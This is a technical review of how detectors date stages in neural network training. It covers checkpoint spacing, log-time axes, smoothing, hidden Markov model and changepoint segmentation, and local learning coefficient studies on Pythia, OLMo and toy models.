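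Researchers often analyse only some of the available checkpoints, and the spacing of those checkpoints limits how precisely they can date a change. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 Pythia checkpoints, the last two at steps 96,000 and 143,000, so it can date a change between them only to within a factor of 1.5. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) picks 29 logarithmically spaced steps and rounds each to the nearest checkpoint. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the early checkpoints saved at powers of two to keep the spacing even, which turns the first 1,000 steps into a single interval.

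Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, estimate when Pythia models acquire a skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence. They find the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token is correct, and report the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before. If the skill appears between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, they report step 756, which can be off by up to 244 steps. They locate that first checkpoint by binary search, which works only if a model keeps the skill once it has acquired it, and they checked that this held.

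In the runs of Baherwani and colleagues, the probability of the correct token jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the attention patterns that the task needs appear in the same interval, so timing alone can't show which change came first. They intervene instead, running the earlier checkpoint with the attention patterns of the later one, and this recovers most of the performance. That is good evidence that the missing attention patterns were limiting performance, but it doesn't show that the patterns formed before the probability jumped.

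The spacing between checkpoints also affects how abrupt a change looks. Xu tracks attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text. In OLMo, an open model with about a billion weights, the share of such heads rises from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints at steps 56,000 and 126,000. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the share could have risen steadily over those 70,000 steps. The rise is sharp only compared with the one in Pythia, during which training time grows by a much larger factor.

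Some conclusions hold despite the gaps between checkpoints. Xu reports that in OLMo and a related model, OLMoE, induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks, measured in training tokens. In OLMo, Xu dates induction heads to 23 billion tokens, with the preceding checkpoint at 10 billion, and sinks to 264 billion, with the preceding checkpoint at 117 billion. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 26, but induction heads form first across that whole range. In OLMoE, induction heads are already present at the earliest public checkpoint, 20 billion tokens, so the checkpoints put no upper limit on the ratio.

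Widely spaced checkpoints can change the apparent shape of an event as well as its date. Olsson and colleagues plotted principal components of the training trajectory from a few checkpoints and found a sharp corner. Hoogland and colleagues later used more checkpoints and found a smooth vertex in the same place. They warn that unevenly spaced checkpoints can create such corners by lowering the resolution near the critical time. Spacing also affects which components the analysis finds. Each checkpoint contributes one column to the matrix, so having many early checkpoints gives more weight to variation early in training.

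### Steps or log steps

Plots of training often use a logarithmic time axis. Relabelling the axis can't reorder events, but it changes slopes. By the chain rule,

ds/d(log t) = t · ds/dt

for any signal s. Where one slope is zero, so is the other, so true maxima and minima keep their dates. A threshold on the signal's value also keeps its date. Dates that depend on the size of the slope do not.

Suppose that t is measured in thousands of steps and a signal rises as

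s(t) = t + 0.04(t − 10)³/3

The signal's slope per thousand steps is 1 + 0.04(t − 10)², where t is the step number in thousands, and it is smallest at step 10,000. The slope in log time is t times this. It has a local minimum of 9.26 at step 8,333, compared with a value of 10 at step 10,000. The location of the pause therefore depends on the time axis, even though the signal has no noise. If the coefficient were 0.02 instead of 0.04, the slope in log time would increase throughout, and a detector that used it would find no pause.

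Measuring slope in log time multiplies the ordinary slope by the step number t. Later slopes therefore count for more, so near-plateaus move earlier and steepest points move later. For example, an S-shaped rise centred on step 10,000 with a width parameter of 3,000 is steepest at step 10,000 in ordinary time and at about 11,600 in log time. A fixed slope limit in log time is also a hundred times stricter per step at step 100,000 than at step 1,000.

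Hoogland and colleagues use log time because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training progresses. The choice affects half of their eight LLC boundaries. The LLC switches between rising and falling at steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model and at 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model, so these boundaries would be the same on either axis. It keeps moving in the same direction through the other four, at 900 and 17,000 in the language model and at 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression model. Measuring the slope per step would move these four later, if they still fell within the tolerance. The regression boundary at 1,000 would then be closer to its form at 2,500, while the one at 126,000 would be further from its form at 106,100.

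Essential dynamics is less sensitive to the choice of time axis, because vertices and cusps are properties of the curve's shape and relabelling the times along the curve doesn't move them. This holds only for the unsmoothed curve, because smoothing averages nearby points and the time axis determines which points count as nearby.

### Tokens, learning rate and distance as clocks

Log time is one of several possible replacements for the step count t. For any replacement u that increases with t, the slope with respect to u is the slope per step divided by du/dt, so switching to u moves the same dates as switching to log time and leaves the others unchanged.

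When the batch size is constant, as in Pythia, which processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, measuring time in tokens instead of steps doesn't change where a stage boundary falls within a run. The choice matters more when comparing models. Step 5,000 is about 10 billion tokens in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, so boundaries at the same step would differ by a factor of two in tokens. Such conversions need checking, since Xu's list gives 8.4 million tokens for Pythia's step 8, half of what eight batches contain. The number of tokens processed can also differ from the number of distinct tokens seen. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* describes the last 48,000 Pythia steps as part of a second pass through the data.

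The cumulative learning rate is the sum of the learning rates at every step so far. Because the learning rate scales each weight update, this sum measures how much the optimizer could update the weights. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, two runs from the same starting weights reach nearly the same point after the same total, even if they took different numbers of steps. The argument is only approximate for Adam, which rescales each weight's update and is the optimizer in Hoogland and colleagues' regression runs.

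The language model has a constant learning rate, so its cumulative learning rate is proportional to the step count. In the regression model, the learning rate rises to a maximum halfway through the run and then falls. If it rises linearly from zero and falls linearly back to zero, the form at step 168,900 comes after 23 per cent of the cumulative total and the LLC boundary at step 320,000 after 74 per cent. The gap between them is 30 per cent of the run in steps but 51 per cent in cumulative learning rate. For the pair at steps 34,500 and 40,000, the gap shrinks from 1.1 per cent in steps to about 0.3 per cent in cumulative learning rate. With a tolerance window of fixed width, a pair could therefore count as agreeing on one time axis but not on the other.

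A third option for the time axis is distance travelled, the total length of the path that the weights take. This stretches out periods of rapid change and compresses periods when little happens, so a transition that looks sudden in steps can look gradual. Checkpoints give only the straight-line distances between saved points, which underestimate the path whenever it curves, usually by more when the gaps are longer. On the Pythia grid, the apparent distance per step could therefore drop after step 512 just because the checkpoints become further apart. Distance is also a poor choice of neutral axis for detectors that themselves respond to weight movement.

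### How smoothing shifts a date

Changing the time axis can't move a true maximum, but smoothing can. Suppose a signal rises in a straight line to a peak, then declines a third as steeply. A Gaussian smoother replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, with the standard deviation σ setting how far the average extends. The smoothed peak is 0.67σ after the real one, where the weighted slopes on the two sides cancel. With σ = 1,000 steps, the detected peak is 674 steps late. If the decline is only a ninth as steep as the rise, the delay is 1.28σ.

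Smoothing can also make one signal appear to lead another when both change at the same step. If two signals jump from 0 to 1 at step 10,000 and only one is smoothed, again with σ = 1,000, the smoothed signal passes 0.1 at about step 8,700, because its average includes values from later checkpoints. It therefore appears to lead by about 1,300 steps. Using the same smoother on both signals removes this lead, but signals of different shapes can still shift by different amounts.

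The smoothing widths in Hoogland and colleagues' essential dynamics are large enough to matter. For the regression model, the standard deviation rises from 15 in the first stage to 60 halfway through the second. They don't state the unit, but it is presumably checkpoints, because the outputs are 100 steps apart and a width of 15 steps would smooth nothing. The widths would then be 1,500 and 6,000 steps, although the first stage lasts only 1,000.

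The unsmoothed distance between the network's outputs and each form stays nearly flat for a while, as the definition requires, which is good evidence that smoothing didn't create the forms. These flat stretches also show more realistically how precisely a form can be dated. They run from steps 1,800 to 2,600, 30,000 to 40,000, 90,000 to 125,000 and 150,000 to 190,000. The LLC boundary at 40,000 is at the very end of the second stretch, and the one at 126,000 comes 1,000 steps after the third ends. The other two LLC boundaries are well outside the flat stretches.

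### The smallest lead a grid can support

Suppose one signal crosses its threshold between checkpoints a and b, and another between c and d. The second signal's lag behind the first is between c − b and d − a. The order is certain only if c is at or after b, so that at least one checkpoint shows the first signal changed and the second unchanged. Xu finds that a spectral signal from each induction head is elevated "at or before" the checkpoint where the head passes its threshold. This includes ties, which are not evidence that the spectral signal rises first.

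If one signal changes between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, and another changes between steps 512 and 1,000, the first signal changes earlier, but its lead could be a single step or more than 700. If the second signal changes between steps 1,000 and 2,000 instead, the lead is at least 488 steps.

Turning points need more room than thresholds. The highest value in a series shows only that the peak lies between the neighbouring checkpoints, so each date is uncertain by one gap in both directions. Smoothing adds to this, and the two examples above suggest an allowance of about 1.3σ for each smoothed signal. As a rule of thumb, the order of two turning points is supported only if their dates differ by at least

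gap₁ + gap₂ + 1.3(σ₁ + σ₂)

where each gap is the checkpoint spacing near that signal's date. For thresholds on unsmoothed signals, one gap on a shared grid is enough. Noise in the signals requires a further margin.

In the regression model, the LLC curve uses 190 checkpoints, 100 evenly spaced and 90 logarithmically spaced, while essential dynamics uses 5,000 evenly spaced ones. Near step 40,000, checkpoints are up to 5,000 steps apart for the LLC curve and 100 for essential dynamics, and the smoothing allowance for essential dynamics adds 7,800. Two boundaries there must differ by about 12,900 steps to establish which came first, so the boundaries at 34,500 and 40,000 are too close. The boundaries at 1,000 and 2,500 are also too close, because the required difference there is about 2,200 steps. Only the two later pairs, which differ by 19,900 and 151,100 steps, are far enough apart to support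 the claim that essential dynamics places its boundaries earlier in this run, although smoothing of the LLC curve would raise the required difference further.

In the language model, the forms come 500 and 700 steps after their LLC boundaries. The smoothing width ranges from 50 to 160, but its unit is not given. If the unit is training steps, both differences exceed the largest width. If it is saved checkpoints, which are ten steps apart, the largest width is 1,600 steps and neither difference exceeds it.

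Several runs can reveal an average lead shorter than the checkpoint spacing, provided that the transition falls at different places relative to the checkpoints. If one signal leads the other by 250 steps and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the two signals change in different intervals in about a quarter of runs, and the leading signal is first in all of those. In the other runs, both change in the same interval and are tied. The chance that ten runs all produce ties is about 6 per cent.

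## Which signals recover transitions whose timing is already known?

Nobody knows the true boundaries of an ordinary training run, so some researchers use small tasks where other evidence establishes what the network learns, and compare each detector's boundaries with that evidence. If two detectors each come within 500 steps of a known boundary, they are within 1,000 steps of each other, so detectors that recover known boundaries well must also agree. Two detectors can also agree when both miss the boundary, if they are late by the same amount.

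The broadest comparison of this kind is *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, listed on the site of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It covers 53 measures computed from a network's weights, internal representations or outputs, none of which requires knowing how the network solves its task. It fits a Gaussian hidden Markov model (HMM) to divide a measure's curve over training into phases, so every result in the study depends on how that procedure works.

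### How a Gaussian hidden Markov model produces boundaries

An HMM explains a series by a sequence of unobserved discrete states. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, applied the idea to training. They computed summary statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as the mean and variance, and fitted an HMM that assigns one state to each checkpoint. They used many statistics together, but the steps are the same for a single curve:

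1. The researcher chooses the number of states, often with a criterion that penalises extra ones, as in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026).
2. Each state k gets a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ. While the network is in state k, the model treats the signal at each checkpoint as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from any state to any other between one checkpoint and the next.
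3. An algorithm starts from a rough guess at these numbers and works out how probable each state is at each checkpoint. It uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the means, spreads and transition probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.
4. A second algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states. A boundary falls wherever the state changes.

The probability of a sequence of states together with the observed signal is a product over checkpoints:

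(chance of moving from the previous state to this one) × (normal density of the signal under this state)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of penalties. Suppose two states have means of 0 and 1, both with a spread of 0.2, and the chance of switching at any checkpoint is 5 per cent. A signal value x then adds a penalty of (x − μ)²/0.08, where μ is the mean of the current state, and each switch adds log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. If the signal sits at 1 and dips to 0.4 for one checkpoint, staying in the upper state adds 4.5, while leaving and coming back adds 2 + 5.9 = 7.9, so the HMM stays in the upper state. If the signal dips to 0.1 instead, staying adds 10.1 and leaving and coming back adds only 6.0, so the HMM reports a state that lasts one checkpoint, with a boundary on either side.

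An HMM whose states have equal spreads is nearly the same as penalised changepoint detection, except that it can return to an earlier state when the signal returns to an earlier level. Unequal spreads move the boundary between states. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, which climbs from 0 to 1 around step 10,000, two states with means 0 and 0.95 and equal spreads give a boundary near step 9,900. If the lower state instead has a spread of 0.02, because the signal is almost flat before the climb, and the upper state has a spread of 0.15, because it covers most of the climb, the boundary moves to about step 8,000, where the curve has reached only 0.12. The same procedure can date the middle of one transition and the onset of another, depending on how much the signal varies on each side.

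Two of the model's assumptions fit training badly. The first is that each state has a fixed mean, so the model splits a steady drift into several states, as a changepoint procedure that fits constants does. The second is that each state has a constant chance of ending at each checkpoint. A state with a 95 per cent chance of continuing lasts 20 checkpoints on average. Short stays are always more probable than long ones under this assumption, whereas real stages can last anywhere from a few hundred steps to a few hundred thousand.

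The states can still carry information about known events. Hu and colleagues used the share of checkpoints a run spends in each state to predict when the run converges, defined as the iteration at which evaluation accuracy crosses a threshold. The prediction explained 97.7 per cent of the variance for modular addition and 96.1 per cent for sparse parities, a task in which the model must compute the parity of a few hidden bits in a longer string. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it explained 15.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Part of the success is guaranteed, because a run that converges late spends more checkpoints in the states that come before convergence. The result is also an association across runs, and it does not show that states begin or end at the time a run converges.

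### What the 53 measures recover

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* uses ordinary modular addition and a new multilingual variant of it. In ordinary modular addition, researchers have worked out the algorithm that small networks learn and can follow its parts through training. In the multilingual variant, the share of training data in each language controls how much consecutive transitions overlap. Presumably a language with more data reaches its transition earlier, so transitions overlap more when the shares are similar. According to the abstract, overlap arises naturally when a model acquires several capabilities in close succession, and controlled benchmarks for it have been lacking.

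Three measures were most consistently among the best. The LLC is one of them. Another is prediction entropy, which measures how undecided the network's outputs are:

H = −(sum over possible answers of p · log p)

where p is the probability the network gives to an answer. With 100 equally likely answers H is 4.6, and when the network is certain H is 0. The remaining one, PCA effective dimension, measures over how many directions a set of vectors spreads. A common version squares the sum of the variances along the principal components and divides by the sum of their squares. Variances of 4, 4, 0 and 0 then give 64/32, or two effective dimensions.

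Two of the three measures near the top take less compute than the third, which is useful to a researcher choosing a detector. Prediction entropy needs only the outputs on a fixed set of inputs, while the LLC needs a round of sampling at every checkpoint. But the ranking is relative, so a measure can come near the top of 53 and still recover the transitions poorly. With so many candidates, some will also do well in two settings partly by luck. The three measures are of very different kinds, so their high ranking is mild evidence that their dates agree on these tasks, provided the transitions are well separated.

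When the transitions overlapped, recovery fell for all 53 measures. It also fell for an HMM fitted directly to validation accuracy, the network's accuracy on problems held out of training. According to the abstract, this hints at limitations in the HMM-based framework.

### Why overlap defeats the segmentation

For example, suppose a network learns addition in two languages. Its accuracy in each language follows the S-shaped curve from before, but the two curves are centred on different steps. The signal is the average accuracy over both languages. An HMM has three states with means 0, 0.5 and 1 and equal spreads, so its boundaries fall where the average passes 0.25 and 0.75, as long as the penalty for switching states is small.

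| True transitions (step) | HMM boundaries (step) | Checkpoints in the middle state, one every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 30,000 | 10,000 and 30,000 | about 40 |
| 10,000 and 12,000 | 9,650 and 12,350 | 5 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 8,900 and 11,100 | 5 |

The dates in the second row are each only 350 steps out, but the HMM gives nearly the same dates when both languages change at once, because it uses the middle state for the climb itself. That state lasts five checkpoints in both cases, so its length doesn't distinguish two close transitions from a simultaneous one. If switching states is heavily penalized, the HMM skips the middle state in the last two cases and reports a single boundary, at step 11,000 or step 10,000. A researcher could easily tell the cases apart using the run's separate accuracy for each language, but averaging and segmentation lose that information.

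The HMM's failure on validation accuracy is therefore important for interpreting the other results. When the HMM misses a transition in a signal such as the LLC, the signal may not have responded to the transition, or it may have responded and the HMM may have put the boundary elsewhere. The first explanation largely doesn't apply to validation accuracy, because it measures the capabilities that the network acquires at these transitions. The failure is mostly due to the segmentation, or to averaging that merges the capabilities before segmentation begins.

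The HMM may not be the only source of error, because some of the 53 signals could be both insensitive and badly segmented. Its error on the accuracy curve can't simply be subtracted from the other scores, since it could do better or worse on a curve that rises and falls. Running a different segmentation method over the same 53 curves would help separate the two problems. If recovery improved for validation accuracy but not for some other measure, the problem would lie in that measure.

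A small project suggests that the problem may lie in the signal instead. *Developmental stages in multi problem grokking*, written for a course on AI alignment, trained a toy transformer on modular addition and modular multiplication at the same time and varied the ratio between them. The test loss showed faster grokking for whichever problem was more common, and the LLC fell correspondingly earlier. Yet the LLC curve, read directly, without an HMM, had much the same shape at every ratio and showed no separate stages for addition and multiplication. The two tasks may share so much of the network that there was only one structural change to find, or the LLC may have merged two changes because it is a single number for the whole network.

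### A toy model whose stages theory can name

In the studies above, the known timing ultimately comes from measuring performance. The toy model of superposition allows a different check, because the configurations in which the network can settle can be derived mathematically. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derived some of these configurations and then looked for them in training runs. Hoogland and colleagues' study of transformers followed from this work, but few later testbeds have as firm a reference.

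The network receives six numbers, of which only one is non-zero at a time, squeezes them through a layer of two numbers, and tries to reconstruct them. Its output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a table of weights with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. With room for only two dimensions, the arrows get in each other's way, and Chen and colleagues prove that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero and training can linger. An input without an arrow can still get a positive bias of 1/12, which is its average value, so that the network always makes the same guess for it. Counting such variations gives 18 known families of critical points, four of which are in the table.

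| Configuration | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Square, constant guess for one unused input | 0.10417 | about 5 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon, constant guess for the unused input | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The LLC values for the pentagons and the hexagon come from counting free parameters. Moving from pentagon to hexagon fixes three more parameters, two for the sixth arrow and one for its bias, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC.

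Chen and colleagues trained the network for 4,500 epochs on 1,000 examples, starting near a square to make it more likely to pass through high-loss configurations. Seven of 30 runs with different seeds had transitions, nine in total. In all seven, each loss plateau matched a configuration on the list, and the LLC estimate jumped at each transition. Another 400 runs from other starting points also plateaued at the predicted loss values. Matching both the height of a plateau and the arrangement of the arrows is a stricter test than matching only the timing.

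The two transitions differ more in size in the loss than in the LLC. The step from the square to the pentagon lowers the loss by 0.035, about five times the 0.007 drop from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess. The LLC rises by 2 at the first transition and 1.5 at the second. A changepoint procedure with a moderately high penalty could therefore find one boundary in the loss and two in the LLC, although both signals change at both transitions.

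There is less evidence about exact timing. Chen and colleagues measured the LLC every 30 epochs and smoothed it over six measurements. This spreads a sudden jump over about 150 epochs, so a shorter lag between loss and LLC would be hard to see. They report no lags. The estimator also returned negative values in the most degenerate configurations. It still ranked the configurations correctly, so a detector that looks for jumps would work, but one that relies on the value itself would fail. Adjusting the sampler's step size to each configuration fixes the negative values, but this requires already knowing which configuration comes next.

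Theory doesn't predict when transitions happen in gradient training either. The formula that weighs loss against LLC predicts that a Bayesian learner switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 601 samples, and in the experiments the switch came between 600 and 700. But gradient training never made that switch in the runs Chen and colleagues examined. So the theory shows that a plateau is a real configuration, but the loss and the weights are still needed to tell when training leaves it.

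The same stepwise pattern, with one signal falling as the LLC rises, has since appeared in reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trains an agent to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese and tracks the LLC alongside regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance. The reference for each phase is the agent's policy, which a person can check by watching where the agent goes.

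### TRACE and the limits of annotated text

Detectors are harder to test on language, because no theory lists the stages. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, generated 25,000 artificial sentences in which every word is labeled with its part of speech and semantic role, such as agent or patient. They trained transformers with one, two and three layers (about 110,000, 339,000 and 749,000 parameters) and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. The labels specify what there is to learn but not when the network learns it, so they are a weaker reference than the toy model provides.

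Their geometric signals are a curvature score and the intrinsic dimension. The curvature score is the trace of the Hessian divided by the square root of its effective rank, which measures how many directions share the curvature. The intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the network's activations locally. The estimator divides each activation vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest neighbour. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios and takes the reciprocal of the average, so an average of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10.

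| Signal | What happens in the three-layer model |
|---|---|
| Curvature score and intrinsic dimension | The curves cross around step 5,000 |
| Probe confidence, second layer | Dips at the crossing |
| Probe confidence, third layer | Rises around the crossing |
| Accuracy of output categories | Improves fast and settles early in training |
| Mutual information between layers | Often dips near the transition, but is too volatile to date it |

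In the one-layer model, the crossing comes after step 30,000. Aljaafari and colleagues give no step for the two-layer model. They conclude that the signals align consistently, and in their abstract they include the accuracy of syntactic and semantic categories among those signals. Their results support a narrower conclusion. Output accuracy, the signal closest to a direct record of what the network can do, settles early, while the internal representations keep changing long afterwards.

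The step at which the curves cross depends on the choice of units, because curvature and dimension are measured in different ones. Suppose the curvature score decays as 100 · exp(−t/2,000), where t is the training step, and the dimension stays at 10. The curves cross at step 4,605. If the loss is measured in bits instead of nats, the curvature is 1.44 times as large and the crossing moves to step 5,338, though the network is the same. A crossing also combines two signals into one date, so it can't show whether they agree. To test that, each curve would need its own boundary, such as the step at which the curvature has fallen halfway and the step at which the dimension levels off.

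The dip in probe confidence is more informative, since the probes measure something else, but it is ambiguous because Aljaafari and colleagues train the probes on the finished model's activations. Low confidence at an earlier checkpoint may mean that the layer had stopped encoding a category, or that it encoded the category differently from the finished model. Aljaafari and colleagues also match the dip to the crossing by eye, without a tolerance window, on curves averaged over at least five seeds. If the seeds change at different steps, averaging turns several sharp transitions into one broad one, and the broad transitions of two signals can overlap even when the signals rarely change at the same time within a single run.

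## Why do detectors find different numbers of stages?

Detectors can disagree about how many boundaries a run has, as well as when they occur. For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues find four boundaries in the LLC curve at their main setting and eight at a looser one. Their Hessian statistics show only two of the four found at the main setting.

Detectors can find different numbers of stages because a signal doesn't respond to a change, because a sensitivity setting merges or splits stages, or because the change is gradual and has no natural number of parts. Adjusting the setting can separate merged stages, but it can't reveal a change that never affected the signal, and no setting gives the right count for a gradual change.

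### Signals that do not respond to a change

For example, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* trains a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Each head has one circuit that determines which numbers it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them to the output. Each circuit can be written as a matrix, and the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A measure called circuit rank adds up the ranks of these matrices.

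| Stage | Loss | LLC | Circuit rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning | Falls steeply | Rises rapidly | Constant |
| Both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers | Nearly constant | Nearly constant | Constant |
| The heads divide the numbers between them | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Circuit rank cannot show where initial learning ends, whatever threshold is used. Each circuit starts with a rank of 48, the maximum for the head's size, so the measure can detect the network losing structure but not building it.

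The Hessian statistics in the regression run are a less clear case. Hoogland and colleagues attribute the two missing boundaries to the dominance of a few high-curvature directions. But the Hessian curves also turn at about step 20,000, where the main LLC list has no boundary, and the looser LLC setting adds one at 23,000. The strictness of the LLC rule therefore at least partly explains why only the Hessian seemed to detect this boundary.

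### Settings that merge or split stages

The number of LLC plateaus a detector finds depends on its slope tolerance, which matters only where the LLC slows down without changing direction. In the regression run, raising the tolerance adds candidates at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. The rule accepts only points where the slope is locally smallest, so for a given smoothed curve, a higher tolerance can add boundaries but not move existing ones.

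The plateau rule also affects the count, because the list-sorting study treats the flat part of the LLC curve as its own stage, whereas Hoogland and colleagues would treat it as the boundary between a rise and a fall. A curve that rises, levels off and falls therefore has three stages by the first convention and two by the second.

In changepoint detection, the penalty for each cut controls how many stages the procedure finds. Suppose nine checkpoints have losses of 8, 8, 8, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, and the procedure fits a constant to each segment.

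| Cuts | Squared misfit | Total cost with penalty p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 42 |
| After the third checkpoint | 1.5 | 1.5 + p |
| After the third and sixth | 0 | 2p |

With a penalty below 1.5, the procedure reports both boundaries. Between 1.5 and 40.5 it reports only the larger drop, and above 40.5 it reports nothing. If the researcher had saved twice as many checkpoints, so that each value appeared six times instead of three, the procedure would report the smaller drop at any penalty below 3. At a penalty of 2, doubling the checkpoints would therefore make the procedure report one more stage in the same training run.

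For a hidden Markov model (HMM), the two usual criteria for choosing the number of states are

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The lowest value wins. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* uses both criteria. It trains Pythia models on the same text in four different orders: random, or sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. It then fits one HMM to 14 weight statistics from all the runs of the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters.

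If each state has its own mean and variance for every statistic, going from five states to six adds 39 parameters. Under AIC, a sixth state is justified only if it raises log L by more than 39. Under BIC with 1,000 observations, the rise must exceed about 135. Both criteria selected five states from a range of 1 to 20, so the choice between them did not affect the result. An earlier study of Pythia runs also used five states, and the curriculum study followed it to keep the results comparable.

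Both criteria can still accept extra states that only split up a slow drift, and they can also miss a real state. The curriculum study concludes that the order of the text changes how long a run spends in each state but does not create new states. However, a short phase that occurred under only one order might improve the fit too little to justify a sixth state. The number of stages can also exceed the number of states, because a run can return to a state it has already left.

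### Gradual changes have no natural count

Suppose the loss falls in a straight line by a total of one unit over 120 checkpoints. A penalised procedure that fits constants gives these results:

| Penalty | Boundaries (checkpoint number) |
|---|---|
| Above 7.5 | None |
| 1.39 to 7.5 | 60 |
| 0.49 to 1.39 | 40 and 80 |
| 0.23 to 0.49 | 30, 60 and 90 |

Lower penalties produce even more boundaries, and no count is more correct than the others. The problem is visible in the positions. The boundary at 60 disappears when the procedure finds two boundaries and returns when it finds three, whereas in the example with two drops, the first boundary stayed in place when a lower penalty added another. Fitting straight lines instead of constants would remove all the boundaries here.

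Real networks also change gradually. In the list-sorting study, when the model trains on lists whose numbers are closer together, one head copies a shrinking range of numbers and eventually starts to suppress copying instead. The study describes this change as gradual, so a researcher could count the shrinking as the end of one stage, the beginning of the next or a separate stage.

### Two changepoint methods on one signal

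In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) applied two changepoint methods to nearly the same signal, so a difference between the results comes mainly from the methods. They trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 types of sentence pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The signal for each type is the gap in log perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a lower perplexity means that the model assigns a sentence a higher probability.

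Manna and colleagues' version of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, tries every cut and picks the one where the average gap before it differs most from the average gap after it. It always reports exactly one boundary, however many changes there are. Their other method uses ruptures, a Python package by Truong and colleagues, with a cost function that responds to changes in the whole distribution of values, not only in their mean. It can report no boundary, and when it finds several, Manna and colleagues use the first.

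For 24 of the 67 types, the model prefers the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. CUSUM and ruptures give different dates for all 24. The median difference is 4,550 steps in a run of 30,800, and the dates are within 1,000 steps of each other for only one type. CUSUM gives the earlier date for 19 types. The average dates, 5,542 for CUSUM and 6,798 for ruptures, are fairly close only because large differences in opposite directions partly cancel.

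The CUSUM formula explains some of this. It dates a single clean jump correctly, but if the signal drifts in a straight line, the difference between the averages before and after the cut is the same for every cut, so the date depends on noise. If the signal rises quickly and then slows down, the formula picks the earliest allowed cut, and if the rise speeds up, it picks the latest. Seven of the 24 CUSUM dates are at step 350, one of the first checkpoints. The usual CUSUM statistic multiplies the difference by √(t(T − t)/T), where t is the number of checkpoints before the cut and T is the total, which counteracts the bias towards the ends. All 24 dates from ruptures fall on five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750, which may be because the package tests only every fifth position in a series by default.

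The choice of method also changes what the study finds about learning. For nine types, the model prefers the ungrammatical sentences early in training and the grammatical ones late. CUSUM dates the change in these types to step 20,367 on average, far later than in the others. Ruptures dates it to step 6,994 on average, and its averages for all three groups lie within 800 steps of each other. Manna and colleagues prefer CUSUM because it distinguishes the groups more clearly. That is a weak reason to trust its dates, because they defined the groups by comparing the average gap early and late in training, and a statistic that compares averages before and after a cut was likely to separate them.

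### Nested boundaries

A coarse list of boundaries is nested in a finer one if every date in the coarse list also appears in the finer one. The four main LLC boundaries in the regression run are nested in the relaxed list of eight, so the two lists don't contradict each other. Their F1 score is still only 0.67, because F1 penalises every unmatched date. Essential dynamics scored higher against the LLC, at 0.75, despite one very large gap. The covering metric, which compares the stages themselves, gives 0.69 with the coarse list as the reference and 0.67 with the fine one.

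A researcher who suspects nesting can instead report the share of coarse boundaries that have a match in the finer list, which here is 100 per cent. However, a longer list produces more matches by chance. On the logarithmic axis used earlier, the chance that a random date falls within 0.1 decades of a boundary rises from 22 per cent with the four main boundaries to 42 per cent with all eight. The share should therefore be compared with the share that random lists of the same length as the finer list would produce.

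Nesting can also be a by-product of the algorithm. Binary segmentation, which Manna and colleagues use as a fast approximation, cuts the series once and then cuts the pieces, so its finer lists of boundaries always contain its coarser ones. On the straight-line example, it would keep the boundary at checkpoint 60 at every later step, although nothing happens there.

Evidence from other signals is a better reason to believe in a finer division. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the flat stretch around each essential-dynamics form falls inside one of their proposed substages. This is weak support, because four stretches of the same lengths, placed at random along the run, would all avoid the eight boundaries about 30 per cent of the time. The boundary at step 23,000 has stronger support. Around that step, the model stops improving at predictions late in its input but continues to improve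 at early ones, and the Hessian curves turn at about step 20,000. The proposed boundary at step 7,500 has less support, because the closest change in the model's behaviour that Hoogland and colleagues describe, on inputs of unusual size, comes at about step 4,000.

### Reporting how long a boundary persists

A researcher can vary the setting and report the range over which the detector still finds each boundary. In the example with nine checkpoints, it finds the larger drop at penalties up to 40.5 and the smaller one at penalties up to 1.5. Readers can then see which boundaries a stricter analysis would lose, which a count of one or two would not show.

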